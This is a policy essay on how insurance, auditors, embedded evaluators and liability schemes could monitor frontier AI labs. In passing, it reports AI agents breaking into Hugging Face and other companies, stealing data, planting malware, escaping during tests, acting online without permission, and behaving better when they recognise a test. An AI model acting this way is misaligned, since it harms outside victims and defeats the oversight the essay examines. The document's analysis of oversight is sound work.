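Anthropic also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. These may include its promise to protect business customers against intellectual property claims, which OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also make. For most other harms, the customer bears the loss under the labs' contracts. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and CSIS says Anthropic's terms are comparable. A business that pays $500,000 a year and loses $20 million because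 of a model's mistake could recover only $500,000. Such a business has good reason to ask how safe the model is, but there are so few labs that even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers.

A lab's contract with its customers does not limit what it owes to strangers, such as the victims of an attack on a power grid. Strangers also have no contract that entitles them to information from the lab. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which then asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing power to defend the wider community. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when CSIS published its paper in September.

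### Cover at other labs

OpenAI bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Either amount would be small compared with the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI faced.

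The insurers' names and the questions they asked are not public. If dozens of insurers shared the cover, each would have little reason to pay for an inspection.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, and Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives for some cyber and online liability risks since the 2010s. A captive can make a lab set money aside, but it brings in no outside scrutiny unless it passes some of the risk to a reinsurer, which might then ask the questions an ordinary insurer would have asked.

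### Why labs are poor customers

A lab with $131 billion has little need for the insurance it can get. An insurer must charge more than the expected loss to pay its staff and investors, so it might want $9 million a year to cover the imagined lab's accident. If it bought this cover, a rich lab would pay $3 million more than its expected loss each year to avoid a bill it could easily afford. The lab might value cover for a $50 billion catastrophe, but nobody sells that much. CSIS puts the visible limit on cover for the leading labs in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

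A lab also knows far more about its models than an insurer does. If a rich lab were eager to buy cover, the insurer might wonder whether the price was too low. A car insurer can misjudge many drivers and still be right on average, but an insurer covering five labs has little room for error. If each lab had a 2% yearly chance of a $300 million accident, fair premiums would total $30 million a year, and a single claim would equal ten years of premiums.

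Labs can still be insured despite these difficulties. According to CSIS, specialist policies are easier to write when the customer controls the model, because the insurer can check the training data and how the customer tests and manages the model. A lab could show its insurer all of this, which a business that rents the lab's model cannot do. The lab knows more about its model than the insurer does, but this is an obstacle mainly when the lab will not share what it knows or cannot prove it.

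Labs limit access to some of their most dangerous models. Anthropic released Mythos only to vetted users because of its hacking abilities. This is sensible for security, but it keeps most insurers from testing the model. CSIS cites an analysis in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot evaluate the leading models because releases are restricted and public benchmarks are no longer useful.

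### Insurers that exclude AI, cover it or stay silent

A lab's model could also cause losses for thousands of businesses that use it, and their insurers might have to pay. To find out how those insurers treat AI losses, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND spent much of 2026 reading the policy wordings that insurers file with US state regulators. They also examined incident databases, federal lawsuits and state laws. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes their study, which RAND published in September.

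Some insurers exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for injury and property damage caused by generative AI. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers use these exclusions. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion that applies to almost anything to do with AI, including a company's public statements about it. A policy with that wording would give a lab's directors little protection.

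Other insurers expressly cover AI, either with separate policies or by adding it to existing ones. The largest group is silent, meaning that its policies neither expressly cover AI nor exclude it. RAND identified the excluding insurers directly from their filings and inferred the silent group by elimination. One insurer can belong to different groups for different types of policy.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. An insurer can get an exclusion approved without using it, so the approval rate is not the share of policies that exclude AI. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

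CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, in which 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type are excluded. The table counts combinations, whereas RAND classified insurers, so it need not conflict with RAND's finding that most insurers are silent. Some of the exclusions are also ordinary, such as patent infringement, which has long required a specialist policy.

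| Insurer's position | What it could lose from AI | Reason to ask about AI before selling |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes AI | Little, if courts uphold the exclusion | Little |
| Covers AI expressly | Up to the policy limit | Strong on large policies |
| Says nothing | Up to the policy limit, if it loses a dispute | Weak until it recognises the risk |

Insurers with silent policies may be heavily exposed to AI risks without knowing it. CSIS cites a July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent policies that had not been priced for it. AIUC sells express AI cover and would benefit if these insurers became worried, but other evidence also suggests that insurers know little about their exposure. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the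 London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers about AI were based on opinion, and that insurers collected little data on how customers used it.

An insurer that notices the risk may still hope to avoid paying claims. Suppose it has sold a $100 million policy and a precaution would lower the yearly chance of a full claim by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $1 million a year to an insurer that is sure to pay, but only $500,000 to one that expects to win half of its disputes over such claims. The second insurer could not justify a $500,000 inspection.

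Even an alert insurer would mostly be inspecting the business that uses the model rather than the lab, because its contract is with that business. Avalon Re's investors likewise had no contract with the oil firms. After paying a claim, an insurer can generally pursue whoever caused the loss, but only with the rights its customer had, so OpenAI's liability cap would usually limit the insurer's recovery too. The filings RAND studied come from state-licensed insurers, and large companies with unusual risks often buy cover elsewhere, so the study is a better guide to the businesses that use AI than to the labs.

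Abraham and Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They point out that policies that don't mention AI already cover much AI liability, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. They may well be right that most ordinary victims will get paid. But cyber insurance grew into a large market without insurers doing much inspection, and AI insurance could grow the same way.

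### What specialist insurers test

Trout lists AIUC, Armilla, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups that help insurers price AI risk or offer dedicated cover. They compete with some large insurers. Of these, Munich Re has been in the market longest, since 2018.

Munich Re's approach comes closest to testing a model. The insurer and its customer agree on a level of accuracy for a particular use, and the policy pays if the model falls below it. Before insuring an AI tool that screens mortgages, Munich Re evaluated the tool itself. Suppose such a tool handles 10,000 applications a year and the agreed error rate is 2%. The insurer would expect about 200 errors, so 500 in a year would be clear evidence of a problem. A lab's yearly chance of a catastrophe might also be 2%, but the insurer would learn almost nothing from a year without one.

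Other insurers rely more on how a company manages and checks its AI. Beazley's underwriters, for instance, require answers to questions about this governance. They might learn from the answers that nobody at a company is responsible for its AI, but the questions have the same weakness as cyber questionnaires, because a company can follow a sound procedure and still have a dangerous model.

Most of this cover is for businesses that use AI or build products with it. Testudo offers medium and large companies that use generative AI cover against lawsuits. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Its cover includes poisoned training data. AIUC's named customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. These companies are AI developers in a broad sense, but none is known to train the most capable models.

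Armilla offers up to $25 million of coverage per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. If AIUC insured a leading lab for the full $50 million, an inspection that lowered the chance of a full claim by one percentage point would save AIUC $500,000 a year on average, barely enough to pay for the inspection. AIUC's tests could still make ordinary AI products more reliable. They might also influence the labs indirectly if enough businesses refused to buy models that their insurers would not cover.

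### Bonds on data centres

Labs' data centres are attracting much larger sums from outside investors and insurers. S&P Global reports that annual investment in data centres could pass $300 billion by 2027, and that insurers may be unable to cover the largest ones in full. The data centres' lenders and shareholders each have their own insurance requirements.

A bond that finances a data centre normally repays investors from rent or the borrower's other income. Property insurance covers the building against fire or storms, and a surety bond may guarantee that the contractor finishes the work. An engineer who inspects the site for any of these investors looks at its cooling and power supply, and has no reason to ask whether a model running there could attack a power grid.

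No bond sold so far is known to pay out based on how an AI model behaves. Hannover Re's small cyber bond is perhaps the closest, but its payout depends on cloud outages, whatever their cause.

Data-centre owners and computing suppliers may still lose money if an accident ruins a lab. Suppose a lab owes a supplier $50 billion over the coming years, and the supplier could replace only half of that income if the lab collapsed. A 0.1% yearly chance of a ruinous accident would cost the supplier $25 million a year on average, enough to pay for many inspections. But suppliers also earn more when a lab trains larger models, so they resemble shareholders more than insurers. They might press for precautions against the lab's collapse and still welcome a faster race between labs.

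### How incidents and near misses could help set a price

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and the AI claims so far are a poor guide to catastrophes. In the databases that RAND examined, 599 of 713 generative AI incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of 249 lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or training data. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, adds that businesses using AI barely appear in the data yet. These records could help an insurer decide what to ask a lab about its training data, but not what to ask about the risk that its agents might escape.

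Losses also vary enormously in size. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An average of such different losses would be no use for pricing either.

Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence, because they are more common than disasters. If n is the number of times a lab's agents escape in a year, and q is the chance that an escape leads to a serious accident, the expected number of accidents is

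n × q.

Suppose the imagined lab has 40 escapes a year and q is one in 2,000. The expected number of accidents is then 0.02 a year, which gives the same $6 million premium as before. If better safeguards halved the number of escapes, the fair premium would fall to $3 million, and the lab would not have to wait decades to prove its improvement through its accident record.

Estimating q is much harder than counting escapes. If an insurer knew of 80 comparable escapes, about as many as California attributes to OpenAI, and none had caused a $300 million accident, it could be 95% confident only that q was below about one in 27. At that upper limit, 40 escapes a year would cause an average of 1.5 accidents a year. The insurer would need about 6,000 harmless escapes to be equally confident that q was below one in 2,000, and by then newer models might have made the early escapes irrelevant.

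Counts of near misses could still help an insurer compare labs, provided it also knew how much testing each had done. Otherwise, a lab that tested thoroughly would find more problems and pay higher premiums than a careless one. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. An insurer could charge less to a lab with a lower rate in the same tests, even without knowing how often such behaviour leads to disaster.

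CSIS proposes a national AI incident database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report problems in confidence. Confidentiality would encourage labs to report. An insurer that saw only anonymous totals could estimate the risk of the whole industry, but to reward a particular lab it would need that lab's own figures, which it would have to get through its contract.

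AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests another source of data. The US government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate the losses from hypothetical attacks. A similar exercise for AI would improve estimates of how much a catastrophe might cost, which insurers cannot learn from near misses. They would still need near-miss data to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

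### Who with money at stake inspects a lab now

No public evidence shows that any insurer or bond investor has examined a leading lab's unreleased models or has the right to demand changes to them. OpenAI's insurers may have asked probing questions in private.

Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for its directors' insurance, so insurers have at least responded by charging more. Anthropic's share sale also gives these insurers an unusual opportunity to ask about safety tests when they meet senior managers before the sale. But they would mainly care whether shareholders might sue for being misled, so a frank warning about a dangerous model could satisfy them even if the model stayed dangerous.

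New shareholders in Anthropic will have more money at stake than the insurers but little power. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and business partners will mostly hold non-voting shares. A trust elects the majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic designed this arrangement partly to protect its safety mission from investors, who might object to a costly delay, but it would protect Anthropic equally well from investors who wanted more caution.

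| Outsider | What it could lose | Known access to safety work | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurers | Claims up to the policy limit | None | Price, conditions or refusal |
| Directors' insurers | Shareholder claims up to the policy limit | Possibly interviews with managers | Price, conditions or refusal |
| Anthropic's new shareholders | Their investment | Public filings | A minority of votes, or selling |
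| Computing suppliers | Income if the lab collapses | None | Contract terms |
| Business customers | Losses beyond a year's fees | Models they can use | Choosing another lab |

Anthropic has agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, as Mowshowitz notes. The evaluators can see far more of its safety work than these investors and insurers can, but don't have to pay if they miss a danger.

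## Who may look inside an AI lab, and what a mandate could change

To judge a lab's safety, an insurer would need to see much of what the evaluators inside Anthropic can see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need confidential information about a lab's models, training, computing power and internal decisions, as well as interviews with its staff. Brundage founded AVERI, which promotes such audits, and Fortune (2026) lists the insurance seller AIUC among AVERI's funders.

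### What a monitor would need to see

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the lab's own staff are using it, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. Safety also depends heavily on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model.

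Insurers can learn as much from a lab's incident logs as from tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that nobody noticed at the time. An insurer with the right to search those records might have found the break-ins sooner.

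| What the monitor would examine | What it might find | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test results | A model can break into a power company's computers | Trade secrets |
| Unreleased models | A danger that public models do not have | Theft of the model |
| Incident logs | Agents often escape during testing | Use of the logs in lawsuits |
| Security systems | A thief could copy a model | Findings that would help a thief |
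| Staff | Managers ignored a warning | Limits on repeating what staff say |

A lab's training methods are very valuable to its competitors, and an insurer that covered several labs might leak one lab's secrets to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material, at the lab's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse documents that nobody outside the lab may read, and report only the result. An insurer could use both methods, but it would be risking a very large sum based on what a few people or an AI system reported.

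Sharing a lab's secrets with outsiders also gives attackers more targets. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and that attackers probed its systems in May. METR believes neither group reached sensitive information, but it has since spent more on security. If 30 insurers jointly insured a lab and each kept its own copy of the inspection report, attackers would have 30 more places to look for it.

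A lab's lawyers might object to written reports because people suing the lab could use them as evidence. Lawyers often raise this objection after cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, laws that would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice but would not free anyone from liability for real harm. A lab might also worry that its insurer would cite a warning to refuse a later claim. The contract could forbid this if the lab fixed the problem by an agreed date.

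Inspecting a lab could also stop bond investors from selling, because US law generally forbids people who receive important information about a company in confidence from trading its securities until the information is public. A fund that found a serious danger might therefore have to keep its bonds and any shares in the lab. It could still press the lab to fix the danger, but many funds would rather not know and stay free to sell. Bondholders could avoid the problem by appointing one inspector, who would see the confidential information and publish only a rating. The rule would restrict insurers less because they don't usually sell their policies on, though their underwriters would have to keep the findings from colleagues who invest the insurer's money.

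### Evaluators with access but no money at stake

Despite these obstacles, two labs have let outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified.

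METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

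Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, not only the categories it announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. An insurer reading the report would get an expert opinion but could check little of it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even insurers who saw all of it might set very different prices.

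Access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report led METR to disagree with the lab in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An insurer could account for such a finding in its contract, for example by requiring a new inspection whenever an evaluator thinks a threshold has been crossed.

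Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The disagreement over the threshold shows that METR will publish an awkward finding, but METR cannot make Anthropic act on one.

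Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company. Equity would give them a shareholder's interest in risky launches. An insurer would not have that interest, but unlike METR, it would depend on the lab for premiums.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors, each with its own subject. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

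The fourth assessor, Apollo Research, has the hardest question, whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

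Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms break that promise. Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a firm answer, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026). An insurer in the same position could at least refuse to renew the lab's policy, which would matter if the lab were legally required to have one.

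### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far an audit relies on what the lab says.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly a particular system, with heavy reliance on the lab's information | The best practice in January 2026 |
| 2 | More confidential information, less trust in the lab's statements, and a look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
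| 3 | Fewer assumptions and wider checks of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough checks to rule out any serious deception by the lab | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic has some features of level 2, including confidential data and staff interviews, but its first report covers only one kind of risk, not the whole company. The OpenAI pilots also go deeper than a normal level 1 audit, but each covers only a small part of the lab. These placements are rough judgements, because none of the evaluators has published a rating on this scale.

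A deeper audit is worth more to whoever bears the risk. Suppose an insurer covers the imagined lab's $300 million accident, and an ordinary audit has a 50% chance of finding that the lab lacks the $2 million precaution, while a deeper one has an 80% chance. If the lab adopts the precaution in half the cases where an audit finds it missing, the ordinary audit saves the insurer an average of $750,000 a year and the deeper one $1.2 million. The insurer would therefore pay up to $450,000 a year more for the deeper audit. METR might want the deeper audit just as much, but it can get one only if the lab agrees.

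Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between. Insurance policies normally last a year, so an insurer that inspected a lab only at renewal could spend most of that year covering models it had never examined.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Labs report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. If so, an auditor could verify every score and an insurer could base its prices on them, and neither would learn much about the danger. Access and a financial stake cannot replace the missing methods,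 though an insurer with a lot to lose might help pay for the research to develop them.

### Verifiers that the labs would choose

Several governments have considered licensing private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers against safety outcomes that the government sets. Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation for this approach, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it combines public accountability with private expertise.

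The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs. California's SB 813 failed this year, and Virginia is studying the idea. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes all four and their shared weakness: a developer would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies it.

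Many existing assessors are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press notes. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that make it harder for labs to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for other ways of paying auditors. For instance, a government could collect a fee from every lab and assign the auditors itself.

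Rewarding certification with legal protection can also weaken insurers' incentive to monitor labs. SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, and Ball (2025) proposes that labs that opt in to certification be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. If a criminal then used a certified lab's model to attack a power grid, the victims could not make the lab pay, and its insurer would have no claim to pay either. The insurer would therefore have no reason to look for that danger in advance. Connecticut's law weakens that incentive less, because a certificate helps a company in court without fully protecting it.

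Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield expect verification to also help insurance by giving insurers an independent basis for judging catastrophic risks. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* quotes a similar view from the insurance industry, that audits would remove much of the guesswork. Both effects are plausible, so a law that required verification and left liability in place would suit insurers better than one that reduced liability in exchange for verification.

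### Would an insurer be a better referee?

The Institute for Law & AI's essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has its own capital at stake. But labs would choose and pay their insurers too, so insurers might not behave any differently.

Suppose a verifier earns $1 million a year from the imagined lab and will lose the contract if it insists on the $2 million precaution. If it says nothing and the lab has an accident, the damage to its reputation will cost it $20 million in future business. The precaution would lower the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point, so saying nothing costs the verifier an average of $200,000 a year but keeps the $1 million contract. An insurer that made the same $1 million profit from the lab, and had covered the accident in full at a fixed price, would lose $3 million a year by saying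 nothing, so it would rather insist on the precaution and lose the customer.

The essay is therefore right that an insurer's capital makes it a more reliable judge. But an insurer that can charge for the danger does not have to insist on the precaution. The fair premium is $6 million for the careless lab and $3 million for the careful one, and an insurer could make the same profit from either. It may sell an expensive policy to a lab that falls below a set standard, whereas a verifier can refuse to certify that lab.

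The lab could also still shop around. Suppose five insurers estimate its yearly chance of an accident at 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. Their average, 2%, is correct, but the lab will buy from the insurer that estimates 1% and charges only $3 million. That insurer thinks halving the risk would save it $1.5 million a year, so it has no reason to ask for a $2 million precaution. A mandate would make this worse if it forced every lab to buy cover but let each lab choose the insurer that knew least.

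One remedy would be to combine the two proposals, so that insurers chose the lab's auditor and every insurer bidding for the policy saw the same report. Brundage told Fortune that insurers could push for audits, although the article's example concerns businesses that use AI, not the labs. Brundage and colleagues expect labs to share unredacted reports with their boards and sometimes with regulators. A mandate could require labs to share them with insurers too.

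### Trout's narrow, deep mandate

Trout's 2025 paper addresses the shopping problem by proposing that labs buy their mandatory insurance from a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the labs. The mandate would cover only catastrophes, for large amounts, and a lab could not satisfy it with a pure captive, which insures only its owner. Trout rejects a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate, under which labs would insure many ordinary risks for small amounts with almost any insurer. Trout would also make liability for catastrophes strict, or place it on the developer alone, so that the insurer knew what it was covering.

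Suppose five labs own a mutual that covers each of them for $20 billion, Trout's estimate of the most that insurers could provide for one company. A precaution at one lab would cost it $10 million a year and lower its yearly chance of a full claim by 0.1 percentage points, which would save the mutual an average of $20 million a year. If members share losses equally, the lab would save only $4 million of that and would skip the precaution. The other four would save $16 million, so they have good reason to make the mutual require it.

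But an uninsured lab that could afford a $20 billion claim would save the whole $20 million a year by taking the precaution, so it would already have a reason to take it. For such a lab, the mutual would partly be restoring an incentive that its own insurance had weakened. The mutual would reduce harm overall only if the race between labs leads them to neglect the danger, as Trout believes. The other labs' engineers are among the people best placed to notice such neglect.

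A mutual could also settle many of the disputes over access. It could employ its own inspectors, who would see every lab's secrets and tell the members only what they needed to know. But all the members would be labs. They would agree to stop any one lab from being unusually reckless, but they might also agree on standards that suited them all and endangered everyone else. The nuclear mutual works alongside a regulator that can close its members' plants, and an AI mutual would need a regulator with similar powers.

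### Making labs pay for one another's accidents

A government could give labs a stake in each other's safety without requiring insurance. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes requiring the other labs to pay the rest when a lab causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage. The proposal is modeled on the guaranty funds through which US insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

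If a lab with $10 billion of assets caused $30 billion of damage, its four rivals would owe the remaining $20 billion, or $5 billion each in equal shares. If the yearly chance of such an accident were 0.1%, removing the danger would save each rival $5 million a year on average, ten times the cost of a $500,000 inspection. A surety with a $300 million bond on the same lab would recover a third of its payment from the lab's assets and lose $200 million in the accident, so removing the danger would save it only $200,000 a year on average.

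The lab would have to spend everything it had before the others paid, so it would still have a reason to be careful. Friedman considers relaxing this rule for a lab whose failure would do more harm than good, for instance because its staff and models would go to a less careful company. The other labs' money could then be a loan to the lab. Friedman also argues that any carelessness the scheme caused would give the labs more reason to watch one another.

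Labs would find it difficult to monitor each other, however, because they are especially reluctant to let competitors read their records. Friedman suggests that labs could agree on outside audits or form a mutual insurer, and that the law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules, which restrict cooperation between competitors. The threat of a shared bill may also not be enough to make labs cooperate before something goes wrong. It was not enough for nuclear utilities before Three Mile Island.

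Each lab's share of the bill would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Outsiders could easily check those figures without seeing a lab's secrets. But a lab that spent heavily on safeguards without becoming smaller would pay the same share as before, so the formula would mostly reward labs for scaling back. An independent audit score would be a fairer measure, if auditors could produce one.

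### Government cover for harm nobody can insure

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover disasters too large for any insurer. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay the government a fee for each training run. If experts estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance that a run would lead to a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million.

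Trout acknowledges that no government could compensate anyone after human extinction. For this kind of harm, the fee works as a tax, and it could still discourage the risk because the lab would pay it before training the model.

Instead of inspecting labs, the government would survey experts, including the labs themselves. To reward honest answers it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. If x is the share who give a certain answer and y is the average share that the experts predicted, everyone who gave that answer earns an information score of

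log(x / y).

Suppose 40% of experts say the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100,000, but the group's average prediction was that 20% would. Those experts each score log(40/20), or about 0.69. The other 60%, whose answer was predicted to come from 80%, each score log(60/80), or about −0.29. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it do. An expert who expects most of the others to be honest will therefore expect an honest answer to score highest.

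A survey would get around several barriers to access. A lab's engineers could report that a danger was serious without revealing how they knew. METR's staff could do the same with evidence that Anthropic had redacted, if their agreement allowed it. Trout expects a survey to cost less than government inspections and to be less likely to expose the labs' secrets.

A lab would still have a reason to play down the danger, since a higher estimate means a higher fee. Trout would either make the rewards for honesty very large or ignore a lab's own answers when calculating its fee. The second option might encourage labs to exaggerate the danger of their rivals' models. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers to stop labs from coordinating their answers. Most respondents would be independent experts, who have less reason to lie but also know less about what happens inside the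 labs.

In the sample survey question in Trout's paper, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on that estimate, a lab could not lower its fee by training a model more safely with the same computing power. Trout criticises the US government's old nuclear indemnity fees for the same fault, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power. The survey would also have to cover each lab's safeguards, and the experts would need to know what those safeguards were.

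Trout would spend the fees on safety research that labs choose together. Each project would receive its private contributions plus enough public money to bring the total to

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²,

where each c is one lab's contribution. A project that one lab supported with $1 million would get no public money. If four labs gave $250,000 each, the total would be $4 million, and the government would pay $3 million of it. The formula favours research that helps many labs, which is the kind that a single lab has least reason to fund.

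The table compares these schemes on the two points that matter most for monitoring.

| Scheme | Who examines the lab | What the examiner or its owners could lose in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the lab | A nonprofit or company that the lab invites | Reputation |
| IVOs | A licensed firm that the lab usually chooses | Reputation and perhaps its licence |
| Mandatory insurance, competing insurers | The insurer that the lab chooses, or its auditor | Claims up to the policy limit |
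| Mandatory insurance, one mutual | The mutual's engineers | The member labs share the claims |
| Shared liability | The other labs or an auditor they hire | Damages the lab cannot pay |
| Government indemnity | Nobody, as experts answer a survey | Survey rewards, but not the damage |

### Objections to a mandate

Critics doubt that anyone can price this risk. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers cannot rely on past claims, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use safety test results instead. A wrong price could bankrupt the insurer, though it would not remove the incentive to inspect. A price that failed to distinguish safe labs from dangerous ones would give labs little reason to improve.

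The insurance market may also be too small to support a mandate. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer businesses that use AI billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the insurers shared data and standards, but they do not expect ordinary insurance to cover the worst catastrophes. A law that required more cover than anyone sold would in effect ban the largest models. A mutual could avoid this shortage by collecting money from its members after an accident. If a mutual of five labs had to pay a $20 billion claim, each lab would owe $4 billion, about 3% of the money Anthropic has on hand. A smaller lab might be unable to pay, so the mutual would have to check its members' finances as well as their safety.

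Another worry is that insurers would use their influence to weaken the law. Trout replies that insurers have sometimes lobbied for stricter safety rules, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. But insurers also pay fewer claims if the law makes it harder for victims to sue. A rule that halved the imagined lab's accidents and a rule that halved what its victims could recover would each save the insurer $3 million a year, but only the first would make anyone safer. A mutual owned by labs would have even more reason to seek the second kind of rule. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by settling who is liable, and for how much, in the same law that required the insurance.

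Finally, politicians might treat the mandate as a reason not to regulate. Trout answers that insurance should supplement regulation, and that insurers' risk models would help governments write better rules later. Insurance might work that way, but legislatures might still choose not to regulate. The proposals that offer labs protection from lawsuits in return for certification show that some lawmakers are already willing to trade public rules for private oversight. A mandate would be safer if it stated that buying insurance satisfied no other legal duty. Trout would also give the government indemnity an expiry date, so that lawmakers would have to review it.
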